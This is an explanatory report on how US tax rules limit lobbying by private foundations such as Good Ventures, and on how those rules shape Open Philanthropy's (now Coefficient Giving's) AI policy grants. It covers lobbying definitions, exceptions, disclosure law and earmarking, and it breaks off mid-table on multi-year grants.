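# Lobbying limits on private foundations and the line between research and advocacy in Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants

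## Who are the funder, its donors and its grantees, and what kinds of organisation are they?

Good Ventures Foundation is the charitable foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. The foundation owes a penalty tax if it pays a group to lobby Congress for an AI bill. But it can give a charity money for the charity's general work. If the charity then decides to spend part of that money lobbying for the same bill, the foundation owes no tax, provided the two never agreed that the money was for lobbying.

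The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, gives an example in *General support grants to public charities*. A charity that has received a general grant tells the foundation that a small part of its work is trying to change a state's mental health laws. Nobody has set the grant aside for that lobbying, so the grant triggers no tax even if the charity later spends the money that way.

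The rule matters for AI policy because Moskovitz and Tuna are the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety and AI policy work. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Some critics say it underfunded the groups trying to get AI laws passed, while others say its grants for research and fellowships were themselves a way of influencing government. Judging either complaint requires separating what the law forbade from what the funder chose not to do, and that depends a good deal on which organisation was paying whom.

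### The donors and the money

Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Tuna by Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy. Tuna recalled that when they began, most people told them to follow their passions, which did not get them very far. They hired no foundation staff and instead teamed up with GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. The joint project grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its AI funding goes back to 2015.

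Coefficient Giving (2025) presented its change of name as a move from serving mainly one couple to serving many donors, and turned its programme areas into funds that other people can pay into. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. On those round figures, Good Ventures still supplied about four-fifths of the money.

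AI takes a large and fast-growing share of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for a young field) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expected the 2026 figure to pass $1 billion. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger had warned in his March letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

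Nobody should read these totals as spending on policy. They lump several kinds of work together, and technical safety research alone received $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The grants that Coefficient Giving chose to highlight in 2026 also lean heavily towards research:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. This is the funder's largest AI safety grant so far.
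- More than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control.
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on the progress of AI and runs benchmarks.
- An initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that draws other mathematicians into AI safety.

The portfolio also includes policy work. Tuna described three aims to Stanford PACS. The first is to help the public and governments see what the most advanced AI systems can do, so the funder pays for tests of dangerous capabilities and for journalism. The second is to develop safeguards against the worst outcomes, through technical research and think tanks that work on policy responses. The third is to invest in people who will work on AI safety and governance, including inside government. In 2026 the funder hired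 Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort under that name had five fellows, and MATS now takes around 100 at a time. According to Berger's letter, MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at government institutes.

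### Why the funder "recommends" grants

Press reports often describe a grant as coming from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. This is legally imprecise, because the staff who choose the grants do not work for the organisation that pays the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that most employees belong to one of two entities, neither of which makes grants. Coefficient Giving Research, a nonprofit, studies possible causes and evaluates results. Coefficient Giving LLC employs the people who investigate a proposal, recommend it and handle the payment.

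The money comes from a separate source, which may be Good Ventures Foundation, a donor-advised fund, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund or a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors. Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, which describes the structure under the old name, listed Good Ventures first among the usual payers. It noted that the foundation has no employees, so it relies on the adviser's staff for research and recommendations.

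The distance between adviser and donor is therefore a legal one more than a practical one. Tuna chairs the boards of both staff entities, and Moskovitz and Berger sit on both. But the legal distance has consequences. Each payer falls under its own rules, so the same recommendation to support the same think tank can carry tight restrictions if Good Ventures Foundation pays and much looser ones if the Action Fund does. (How the funder came to divide itself up this way, and how much money sits in each part, is a longer story.)

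### Five legal forms

Most of the organisations in this report are exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c) of the US tax code. Charities are exempt under section 501(c)(3), and the code divides them into two kinds.

A private foundation, such as Good Ventures Foundation, usually gets its money from one family or company and spends most of it on grants to others. A public charity typically draws support from many people or from government. Public charities include churches, schools and hospitals, as well as many think tanks and research groups. A new charity counts as a private foundation unless it shows that it qualifies as a public charity. According to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*, foundations are treated more strictly because they are less open to public scrutiny.

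A public charity may do some lobbying, but a private foundation must generally pay a tax of 20 per cent on anything it spends on lobbying, and a further 100 per cent if it fails to correct the spending in time, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress.

A 501(c)(4) organisation, or social welfare organisation, is also tax-exempt but is not a charity in this sense. It may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, but its donors generally get no charitable deduction. The Action Fund has this form.

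A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, known as the sponsor. The donor gives money to the sponsor, which then has legal control of it. The donor keeps only the privilege of advising where the money should go, though in practice donors open these accounts in order to give that advice.

A limited liability company (LLC) is an ordinary business form with no tax exemption. Some very rich donors use one instead of a foundation, and the best-known example is Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review explains that the owners can make grants, invest in companies and pay for political work from a single entity, disclose less, and take the money back if they change their minds. They get no tax deduction for the money they put in, but Inside Philanthropy notes that they can deduct the company's gifts to charities on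 their own tax returns. Coefficient Giving LLC has the same legal form but a different role, as it employs staff and makes no grants.

| Form | Can donors deduct their gifts? | May it lobby? | May it take part in elections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | No, in effect: it pays a penalty tax on lobbying | No |
| Public charity | Yes | Yes, up to a limit | No |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | Generally no | Yes, without limit, if the lobbying serves its purpose | Yes, but not as its main activity |
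| Donor-advised fund | Yes, on giving to the sponsor | Only through grants, within the sponsor's own limit | No |
| Limited liability company | No, though owners can deduct its gifts to charities | Yes | Yes, under campaign finance law |

The "yes" entries in the deduction column have different limits. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a donor can deduct cash gifts to public charities worth up to 60 per cent of a year's income, against 30 per cent for gifts to private foundations. Either limit can make the deduction worth less than it sounds for someone whose fortune is many times their annual income.

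As the table shows, donors who want the tax benefit must accept limits on political activity, most of which they can avoid by giving up the benefit. The Supreme Court defended this arrangement on roughly the same ground in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). A group had argued that the limit on charities' lobbying violated its freedom of speech. In Chung's summary, the Court answered that Congress had not stopped the group from speaking but had only chosen not to subsidise its speech. The group could still lobby through a 501(c)(4) organisation and keep a separate charity for its other work.

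### Research, advocacy, lobbying and electioneering

People who argue about the funder's record often use these four words loosely, which causes much of the disagreement. One imaginary policy can show how the words differ. Suppose some people want AI companies to test every new model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

A group does research when it designs such tests, runs them and publishes the scores. It engages in advocacy, which is any effort to win support for a policy, when it writes an essay arguing that the government should require the tests, or urges a federal agency to adopt them under its existing powers. It lobbies when its director asks a senator to vote for a bill requiring the tests, or when it asks its readers to call the senator's office about the bill. If it buys an advertisement telling voters to re-elect the senator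 for backing the bill, it is electioneering, which no 501(c)(3) organisation may do.

Lobbying, as tax law defines it, is only one part of advocacy, so a charity can do a great deal of advocacy without lobbying. Speaking to an agency about something other than legislation generally does not count as lobbying, and neither does discussing a broad social problem without getting into particular bills. Chung points out that an appeal to the public can be lobbying even when it names no bill, while a study of a pending bill may fall outside the definition if it is nonpartisan analysis. The line between advocacy and electioneering can also be unclear. A charity may take positions on policy in an election year, but an advertisement that names a candidate and runs shortly before the vote starts to look like campaigning.

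Fellowships are harder to classify as research or advocacy, because paying for someone's training, or for a year's work in a government office, produces neither a study nor a request to vote for anything. Fellowships may still change what government does, which is why the funder's critics care about them.

The funder has been involved in legislation in housing, where it was the earliest major backer of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which wants cities to allow more building. In his letter, Berger lists SB 79, a California housing law, among the organisation's biggest wins and says its grantees led the effort to pass it. In the AI entry on the same list, he mentions no law and credits the funder with starting a field and supporting researchers and organisations within it.

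The same federal tax code governed both sets of grants, so it probably does not explain the contrast by itself. Berger says that in the early years the funder put its money mainly into training and young research centres because the field was tiny and short of talent and strategic clarity. That explanation fits 2015 better than a year in which the funder expects to commit over $1 billion.

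## What does US tax law count as lobbying?

Under Treasury regulations, a charity can publish a report concluding that Congress should pass a particular AI bill and give it to every senator without lobbying for tax purposes, but emailing one Senate aide two sentences in favour of the same bill counts as lobbying. The regulations include dozens of worked examples to show the distinction.

The main definition is in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The Treasury wrote it for public charities that opt to have their lobbying measured by what they spend. The rule for private foundations, *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses the same definition with nearly the same exceptions. Charities that have not opted in fall under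 an older, vaguer test, which the IRS kept separate in *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990), the document that introduced and explained the current rules.

### Direct lobbying

A message is direct lobbying if it goes to a legislator or a legislator's staff, refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. An email telling a Senate aide that the imaginary AI testing bill deserves support is direct lobbying, but an email that explains how the tests work without mentioning the bill is not. The law firm Adler & Colvin points out that a message that discusses a bill without taking a view on it isn't direct lobbying either.

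Messages to officials outside the legislature count as lobbying only if the official may help to shape the legislation and the main purpose is to influence it. *Private Foundation Grants to Public Charities Engaged in Advocacy on Environmental Issues* (1999), from the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, gives two examples. Meeting a senior official of the Environmental Protection Agency to discuss proposed air rules is not lobbying, but asking the same official to testify before Congress in favour of renewing the Clean Air Act is lobbying.

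"Legislation" covers action by Congress, state legislatures and local councils. Caplin & Drysdale also include foreign legislatures, and on that reading, pressing members of a foreign parliament to amend an AI law would be lobbying. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent becomes legislation as soon as the President's representative starts negotiating it, so a group campaigning for an international AI treaty could be lobbying well before the treaty reaches the Senate. The IRS also treats a Senate vote on a nominee for the executive branch as legislation.

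"Specific legislation" includes any specific legislative proposal that the organisation supports or opposes, even if nobody has introduced it as a bill. In one example in the eCFR, a group praises a law passed in another state and urges readers to ask their own legislators for the same. The group has referred to specific legislation even though its own legislature has no such bill. The older rules for foundations referred to legislation about to be submitted. The IRS dropped that wording because people fight over proposals long before anyone introduces them, and because effective lobbying can stop a bill from being introduced at all.

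According to Caplin & Drysdale, the rules give no clear test for how detailed an idea must be before it becomes a "specific proposal", though very general calls for reform are safe. "Congress should take AI risk seriously" is plainly general, while "Congress should require a licence to train any model above a given amount of computing power" probably is not. A lot of AI policy writing falls between those two, and careful lawyers could disagree about it.

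### Grassroots lobbying

A message to the public is grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it and also contains a call to action. The regulation recognises four kinds of call:

- telling readers to contact a legislator or legislative staff, or another official involved in shaping the legislation if the main purpose is to influence it
- giving a legislator's address, telephone number or similar details
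- supplying a petition, postcard or the like for readers to send
- naming a legislator who will vote on the bill as opposed to the group's view, as undecided, as the reader's own representative, or as a member of the committee considering it.

Without one of these, almost nothing a group tells the general public about a bill counts as lobbying. The eCFR describes an advertisement attacking a farm bill and complaining that most senators from the Farm Belt states inexplicably favour it. The advertisement is not lobbying because it names no individual senator, but naming one who supports the bill would make it lobbying, even if it never asked anyone to contact a legislator.

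The IRS called its own definition "very lenient" and accepted that it would not cover plenty of clear advocacy. A stricter draft in 1986 had drawn more than 10,000 written comments, and the agency held public hearings and rewrote it. The 1988 version, which treated far fewer messages as lobbying, drew fewer than 100 comments.

The agency did add a narrower rule for paid advertising. If an advertisement appears within two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill by a full legislature or a committee, but not a subcommittee, the IRS presumes that it is grassroots lobbying even without a call to action. The advertisement must take a view on the bill's general subject, and it must either refer to the bill or encourage the public to communicate with legislators on that subject. The group can rebut the presumption by showing that it regularly runs such advertisements regardless of the legislative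 calendar, or that the timing was unrelated to the vote. The regulation's list of mass media consists of television, radio, billboards, and newspapers and magazines of general circulation. The rule is still in force in 2026, but the list does not mention online advertising.

### Ballot measures

When voters decide a question themselves, the regulation treats them as the legislature. A message to voters that refers to a ballot measure and expresses a view on it is therefore direct lobbying, even without a call to action. For example, a foundation that paid for a billboard supporting a state initiative on AI safety would be lobbying. The measure becomes specific legislation when its backers first circulate the petition for signatures.

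Leaving out a ballot measure's name does little to keep a message from counting as lobbying. The Parks Foundation, a private foundation, ran radio advertisements around the time of a state ballot in Oregon in 2000, and many of them never named the measures at issue, according to Alliance for Justice's *Parks Case Pauses with Unresolved Questions*. The U.S. Tax Court ruled in *Foundation Taxed for Funding Political Radio Spots* (2015), usually cited as *Parks v. Commissioner*, that a message refers to a measure if it names it, uses terms widely connected with it, or describes its content or effect.

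The foundation appealed over nine advertisements and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Parks Foundation v. CIR* (2017). Nonprofit Issues' *Private foundation and manager taxed on political ads* explains that the judges found the advertisements not educational enough to count as charitable work, and did not decide whether they were lobbying. The ruling also sets no precedent. The Tax Court's test therefore survives, but without an appeal court's endorsement.

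### How far research may take sides

The most useful exception for a think tank covers "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". A study may argue for a position and still count as nonpartisan if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion, but unsupported opinion does not qualify.

The regulations give the example of an organisation that publishes a study finding that a pesticide is extremely harmful and that a bill pending in the Senate is a much-needed remedy. The study also sets out the pesticide's known or potential advantages and names undecided senators on the committee handling the bill. Publishing the study is not lobbying, but the organisation loses the exception if it also uses the study to tell readers to write to those senators. Any of the first three calls to action in the list above has that effect, while identifying the senators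 does not.

By the same reasoning, a think tank could publish a long report on the AI testing bill and conclude that Congress should pass it. The report would need to deal fairly with the cost to small developers and doubts about whether the tests work. Staff could then give it to senators, because the exception covers legislators as well as the public.

To qualify for the exception, an organisation may not limit distribution to people interested solely in one side of the issue. Caplin & Drysdale take this to mean that a report for Congress should go to both Republicans and Democrats. An organisation can also lose the exception through timing. In one example, a broadcaster loses it by showing one of two opposing programmes on pesticides at 8 pm on a Thursday and the other at 7 am on a Sunday.

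Lawyers disagree about how much a report must cover opposing views. Caplin & Drysdale advise that it need not present "both sides", so a report on the harm pesticides do would not necessarily have to include the chemical industry's research. Notes by Silk, Adler & Colvin (2002) are stricter, requiring each presentation to credibly acknowledge both sides. Alston & Bird's *Federal Tax Advisory*, written before the Parks appeal, leaned towards Caplin & Drysdale's view. It read the Tax Court's decision as suggesting that a foundation might avoid the tax by stating true facts that support its own side, as long as it was not inflammatory.

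The stricter reading looks safer. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a "fact sheet" on pesticide bills does not qualify as nonpartisan analysis because it cites experiments that support its conclusions and omits those that dispute them. An AI policy brief that reported only the alarming test results would have the same problem.

The regulations also give the example of a foundation that pays a well-qualified professor to study pesticides and write a book. The foundation takes no position and does not control the content. The professor concludes that pesticides often improve crop yields and argues against pending bills to ban them. The book still does not count as lobbying, because it presents the facts fairly and does not tell readers to contact anyone.

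### Invited advice, broad problems and self-defence

A group may also give technical advice to a legislature or another government body without lobbying if the body, or one of its committees or subcommittees, requests it in writing. A request from an individual member does not qualify. The group's answer must be available to every member of the body that asked.

The Code of Federal Regulations illustrates this with a report opposing a nominee to the Supreme Court. The exception does not apply if the organisation sends the report because a senator's staff telephoned or the senator wrote a letter. But if the committee considering the nomination asks in writing for an evaluation and a recommendation, the organisation can send the report without it counting as lobbying.

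Invited advice can include opinions and does not have to be balanced. In an example from the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, a congressional committee considering scholarships for study abroad asks a foundation how it chooses its own scholars. The foundation may also say whether it thinks Congress should adopt such a programme, because that opinion relates directly to the question. Views on an unrelated subject would need some other exception.

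This matters for AI groups because much of their contact with Congress is informal. A staffer who phones a researcher to ask what is wrong with a draft bill has not made the kind of request the rule requires. During the 1990 rulemaking, one commenter asked the IRS to accept spoken requests and requests from individual legislators. The IRS refused, saying the statute clearly required a written request from an official body.

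Organisations may also discuss broad social and economic problems with legislators and the public, even while a bill on the same subject is pending. They must not address the merits of a specific proposal or directly encourage people to act on legislation. For example, a speaker may brief congressional staff on how AI might help someone make a biological weapon, even in the week of a vote on AI testing, if the speaker does not discuss the bill. If a staffer asks whether the bill would fix the problem, the speaker would need a different exception to answer.

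Finally, a foundation may lobby in self-defence. It can contact legislators about legislation that might affect its existence, powers and duties, tax exemption or donors' deductions, and can even initiate such legislation. According to the Council on Foundations' *Rules of Advocacy & Lobbying*, this exception does not cover attempts to sway the public.

Self-defence covers less than the name suggests. In the Code of Federal Regulations, a foundation that provides nursing care tells a state legislature that private bodies do the job better than the state would. That is lobbying, because the bill would affect only the scope of the foundation's future work and not its legal powers. By the same logic, a foundation could oppose a bill restricting foundations' power to make grants, but not a bill that merely made its AI safety programme less useful. (A smaller exception lets foundations exchange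 information with officials about programmes that they fund, or may fund, together with government.)

### When earlier research becomes lobbying

Suppose a think tank finishes its report on the testing bill in March, and in May mails it to 10,000 people with a letter telling them to write to their senators. The letter is grassroots lobbying. The research costs may count as lobbying too, and that can matter more because researchers' salaries are usually a far larger expense than postage.

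The research costs count as lobbying if the think tank's primary purpose in preparing the report was to use it in lobbying. Even then, only costs paid less than six months before the report's first use with a direct call to action count. In the eCFR's example, an organisation pays $1,000 for a report in January and $500 in February, then first uses it in lobbying on 1 August, so only the $500 counts.

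An organisation can be sure of avoiding this problem if it distributes the report widely without the call to action, either before the lobbying campaign or at the same time. The report's primary purpose is then treated as something other than lobbying. In another example, an organisation spends $5,000 on a balanced report on illegal drugs. It keeps copies at its office for anyone who asks, then posts the report to 10,000 people with a plea to contact legislators, so the whole cost is lobbying. If it had first sent the report to universities and newspapers and advertised it in its newsletter, only the cost of the mailing and the letter would have counted as lobbying. The test is stricter for a one-sided report, whose ordinary distribution must be at least as wide as its lobbying distribution.

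The later-use rule applies only to grassroots lobbying. If a researcher later takes the report to a senator and asks for a vote, that conversation is direct lobbying, but the rule does not make the report itself lobbying. If an unrelated group uses the report in its own campaign, the IRS can count the report as lobbying only with clear and convincing evidence that the original organisation meant it for that purpose, including evidence that the two cooperated or colluded.

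A foundation that paid for the report has still more protection. The Code of Federal Regulations ordinarily leaves its grant untouched when the charity's own costs become lobbying. The grant changes character only if the foundation made it mainly for lobbying, or if it knew or should have known at the time that the charity was preparing the report mainly for that use. (How foundations can safely fund charities that lobby is a subject of its own.)

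### Agencies, standards and company promises

Under these rules, legislative bodies do not include executive, judicial or administrative bodies, so trying to influence an agency's regulation is not lobbying, however hard or one-sided the effort. The eCFR gives two examples of activity that is not lobbying. In the first, an organisation sends a state agency a complete set of proposed rules a week after the state passes a law requiring day-care providers to hold licences. In the second, an organisation's president asks a congresswoman to write to an agency about its proposed regulations. This is not lobbying because the request, although made to a legislator, does not concern legislation.

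The same reasoning covers executive orders and voluntary commitments by companies. The regulation has no example of a voluntary commitment, but a company's promise to test its models is not an act of a legislature, so a charity can urge the company to make it without lobbying.

Technical standards usually don't count as lobbying either. In one example, an organisation writes a safety code for electrical wiring that electricians use widely. Several states turn the code into law, and the organisation sometimes makes trips to lobby for this. The trips count as lobbying, but writing and publishing the code does not, because its primary purpose was public safety and electricians used it independently of any law. A standard for testing AI models could be treated the same way if developers used it. The argument would be weaker for a standard that nobody followed and that was meant mainly for use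 in a bill.

These exclusions leave much of AI policy open to foundations. The US government has made much of its AI policy without new statutes: the export controls on advanced chips that began in 2022, the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI the same year. A private foundation could have paid for campaigns to strengthen all of these without funding lobbying as tax law defines it. The tax rules therefore restrict a funder most when Congress or a state legislature will make the decision, and much less when an agency already has the power to act.

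An organisation may urge an agency to expand a programme without lobbying, even if the agency will then have to ask the legislature for funds. But if the organisation gives the agency a proposed budget to submit to the legislature, it is influencing legislation unless an exception applies. A charity could ask a government AI testing centre to take on more work, but would need to be careful about drafting the centre's funding request to Congress.

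### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which governs the federal lobbying register, defines lobbying differently from tax law. It requires paid lobbyists or their employers to register and report, but does not tax or forbid lobbying. Its definition of a "lobbying contact" covers federal regulations, executive orders, programmes, policies, contracts and grants as well as legislation. Pressing a senior White House official for a stricter executive order on AI is therefore a lobbying contact under the Act, although the tax rules do not count it as lobbying.

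The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers contacts with only some executive branch officials. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) lists the President and Vice President, staff of the Executive Office of the President, the most senior agency posts, generals and admirals, and Schedule C political appointees. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not on the list, so a researcher can talk to an agency's technical staff about AI testing without making a lobbying contact under the Act.

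The Act also excludes some activities that tax law can treat as lobbying, including grassroots lobbying, state lobbying and testimony to a congressional committee, whether or not the committee invited it. It also exempts a written answer to an official's request for specific information, even if the official asked by telephone. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one contact for the same client and spending at least 20 per cent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. An organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if its lobbying costs are $16,000 or less a quarter.

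The table applies both definitions to eight invented cases. The last column shows whether there is a lobbying contact, which does not always lead to registration.

| What an AI policy group does | Lobbying under the tax rules? | Contact under the Disclosure Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a balanced report backing a bill to license AI developers, and sends it to both parties | No: nonpartisan analysis | No: public material |
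| Files a public comment asking for a tighter export control rule on chips | No: an agency rule | No: public comment |
| Testifies on the licensing bill after a committee asks in writing for its views | No: technical advice | No: testimony |
| Emails a senator's aide urging a vote for the bill | Yes: direct | Yes |
| Sends a Senate staffer, unprompted, the text of a model AI bill that it wants introduced | Yes: direct | Yes |
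| Praises the bill in a newsletter for the public and prints a senator's telephone number | Yes: grassroots | No |
| Pays for a billboard backing a state ballot initiative on AI | Yes: direct | No |
| Meets a White House adviser to argue for an executive order on AI testing | No: executive action | Yes |

A research group is most likely to lobby without realizing it when it drafts a model bill, because drafting feels like technical work. Bill text is a specific proposal, and sending it in the hope that a senator will introduce it reflects a view. Since the text contains no discussion of the evidence, it can hardly qualify as nonpartisan analysis. A staffer's request would not exempt it under the tax rules, though a written request from the committee could.

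An entry in the federal lobbying register is therefore poor evidence that a charity lobbied in the tax sense, because the charity may have registered over meetings at the White House. A group that spends heavily on state ballot campaigns may also have nothing to register. Two groups' filings can be hard to compare, because the House guidance lets some organisations, including certain charities, report their lobbying of the executive branch using tax definitions, which cover fewer officials.

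## How can a private foundation pay for a charity that lobbies?

A private foundation can give a charity that lobbies a general support grant. It can also safely fund a specific project of the charity, up to the amount the project will spend on things other than lobbying. If the foundation follows the rules, it owes no tax on either kind of grant, even when the charity spends some of the money on lobbying.

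The charity has a separate limit on how much it may lobby, whoever pays, so its lawyer and the foundation's lawyer often have different figures to check.

### The penalty taxes

Section 4945 of the U.S. tax code (*Taxes on taxable expenditures*) taxes a private foundation on its "taxable expenditures", which include lobbying. The foundation owes an initial tax of 20 per cent of the amount spent. A foundation manager (roughly, an officer, director or trustee) who agreed to the spending knowing it was a taxable expenditure personally owes 5 per cent, up to $10,000 for each expenditure.

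If the foundation does not correct the spending in time, it owes a further 100 per cent. Correction generally means recovering as much of the money as possible. A manager who refuses to agree to the correction owes 50 per cent, up to $20,000.

Suppose a foundation pays a charity $100,000 specifically to lobby for the imaginary AI testing bill. The foundation owes $20,000 in tax, and a trustee who approved the grant despite knowing the rule owes $5,000. If the foundation does nothing to correct the violation, it owes another $100,000, bringing its total cost to $220,000, including the grant. A trustee who resists the correction owes another $20,000, which is the cap on a tax that would otherwise be 50 per cent of the grant.

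According to the IRS, a manager does not owe the tax if they do not know that the grant is a taxable expenditure, or if they rely on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion. This gives trustees a good personal reason to ask a lawyer before approving anything unusual, though the money at stake for them is modest. Their tax is 5 per cent of the expenditure, up to $10,000, while the foundation's tax has no cap.

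In August 2006, Congress doubled the initial tax rates from 10 per cent for the foundation and 2.5 per cent for managers, and also doubled the managers' caps. Many older guides give the earlier rates. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures* still lists the 10 per cent figure, so a reader who checks the regulation instead of the statute will get the wrong rate.

### What counts as earmarking

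Both safe kinds of grant depend on the foundation not earmarking the money for lobbying. A grant is earmarked for lobbying if the foundation makes it under an oral or written agreement that the charity will use it that way, according to the IRS's *INFO 2004-0169* (2004), a letter answering 16 questions from a charity that taught other charities about lobbying. The letter is general information and not a ruling, so it isn't binding, but on these points it mostly restates regulations that do bind the IRS.

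A grant is earmarked for lobbying only if the foundation and the charity agree that it will be used that way, so a foundation can know that a charity expects to lobby without earmarking its grant. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a charity with a budget of more than $7 million asks a foundation for general support and tells it that it expects to lobby in areas related to its mission. The foundation gives the charity $200,000 without earmarking the money, and owes no tax.

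An AI policy group could likewise tell a foundation that it plans to spend a tenth of next year's budget on the testing bill. The foundation could approve of this plan and still make a general grant. It would earmark the money only if it also agreed with the group that the grant would pay for work on the bill.

The charity can even report afterwards that it spent the grant on lobbying, according to *Grants & Lobbying*, a guide from Alliance for Justice, which trains nonprofits in these rules. Because the report comes after the grant, it isn't evidence that the foundation and the charity had agreed to use the money for lobbying, unless other evidence suggests they had.

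When a foundation does earmark part of a grant for lobbying, only that part is taxable. In another example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a foundation gives a charity $150,000 for a project and directs it to hire a named person, who will spend $20,000 of the money on lobbying. Only the $20,000 is a taxable expenditure.

Foundations often state in the grant agreement that no oral or written agreement directs the funds to lobbying. Under the 2004 letter, this statement is enough to show that the funds were not earmarked for lobbying, "absent evidence of an agreement to the contrary". An email from a programme officer saying "we can't write this down, but the money is for the bill" could therefore override it. One of the regulation's examples also rules out an "understanding" by which the foundation may cause the charity to lobby, which suggests that a hint both sides take seriously could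 count as earmarking. Good Ventures' grantees would have these conversations with its adviser's staff, and a careful lawyer would treat the staff's promises as the foundation's own.

Two situations look like earmarking but do not lead to tax:

- A foundation may make a grant on condition that the recipient obtains matching money from a government body. The condition alone does not count as an attempt to influence legislation, even though the recipient may have to persuade a legislature to appropriate the money.
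- A foundation may earmark a grant for a charity's messages to its own members if those messages are not lobbying under the special rules for members. These rules apply only to charities that have opted to have their lobbying measured by spending. Such a charity can tell its members what it thinks of a bill that directly concerns them, so long as it does not directly encourage them to lobby.

### General support grants

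General support is the simpler of the two routes because the foundation doesn't have to do any calculations or get a budget showing how much the charity will lobby. The recipient must be a public charity, and the foundation must not earmark the grant for lobbying. According to the IRS letter, it doesn't matter which method the charity uses to measure its own lobbying.

This protection applies even if the charity later loses its tax-exempt status for lobbying. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation makes a grant to a charity that it knows has overspent on lobbying in some earlier years, though never by enough to threaten its exemption. The charity then spends a large part of its funds on lobbying and loses its exemption. The foundation still owes nothing, because it did not earmark the money and nobody connected with the foundation controlled the charity's lobbying.

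In such a case, the foundation is safe only if the IRS had already ruled that the charity was a public charity. The foundation must also have made the grant before the IRS announced a change in that status and before learning that one was coming. The condition about control could matter to a funder whose staff or donors sit on grantees' boards. A foundation controls a grantee for this purpose if it and its insiders, by combining their votes or positions of authority, can cause or prevent the grantee's action on legislation.

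Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* points out that a foundation cannot use general support to fund one programme within a larger charity, or a project under a fiscal sponsor, which is a charity that receives and manages money for a group without its own tax exemption. A foundation that wants to fund only a university's AI policy centre, for example, has to make a specific project grant.

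### The formula for project grants

For a project grant, the foundation has to look at the project's budget. If it has not earmarked the money, it owes no tax as long as the following holds in each year:

**the foundation's grants to the project ≤ the project's budget − the lobbying in that budget**

For example, a charity might budget $500,000 for one year of a project to promote testing of AI models, with $100,000 for lobbying for the testing bill and $400,000 for research, public education and talking to agencies. A private foundation can give the project up to $400,000 that year. Anything above that is a taxable expenditure.

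| What private foundations give in the year | Taxable amount | Initial tax on the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| One foundation gives $400,000 | None | None |
| One foundation gives $450,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| One foundation gives $250,000 in March and $200,000 in September | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Two unconnected foundations give $250,000 each | None | None |
| One foundation gives $50,000 under an agreement that it will pay for lobbying | $50,000 | $10,000 |

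Neither of the two foundations owes any tax, even though together they have paid for the whole project, including all the lobbying. The formula applies to each foundation separately, and each has given less than $400,000. Alliance for Justice's guide to grants and lobbying gives a smaller example, in which two foundations each grant $50,000 to a $100,000 project that includes $30,000 of lobbying.

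The IRS has accepted this reading. Its correspondent asked in 2003 whether it mattered that a charity had named only other private foundations as planned sources of additional money. The IRS replied in its 2004 letter that the rules do not require a foundation to consider a project's other funders in that situation. Philanthropy New York's *Private Foundations and Legislative Advocacy* (2009) explains that no single foundation's grant necessarily paid for the lobbying.

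Alliance for Justice lists multiple funding sources as a legal requirement for project grants. The regulation does not state this explicitly, but it follows from the arithmetic. If a foundation gives $400,000 and is the only funder, the charity can lobby only by cutting other work that the foundation thought it was paying for. The other money can come from individual donors, fees or a fundraising event, and the charity does not need to have secured it when it applies for the grant.

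The formula adds up only grants "by the same private foundation". On that wording, a grant to the same project from another kind of organisation, such as a 501(c)(4), would not use up any of the foundation's $400,000. This matters for a funder that can recommend grants from several sources, although each source has its own rules.

### Grants that last several years

For a grant of more than one year, the foundation must meet the test in every year. It can measure each year's grant by what it pays that year or by dividing the total equally between the years, but it must use the same method throughout.

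Whether the foundation owes tax can depend on this choice. In the regulation's example, a three-year study of child care problems will cost $200,000 a year, with most of the lobbying at the end. A foundation gives $300,000 in total and pays most of it at the start.

| Year | Planned lobbying | Most the foundation can give | Grant as paid | Grant divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $190,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
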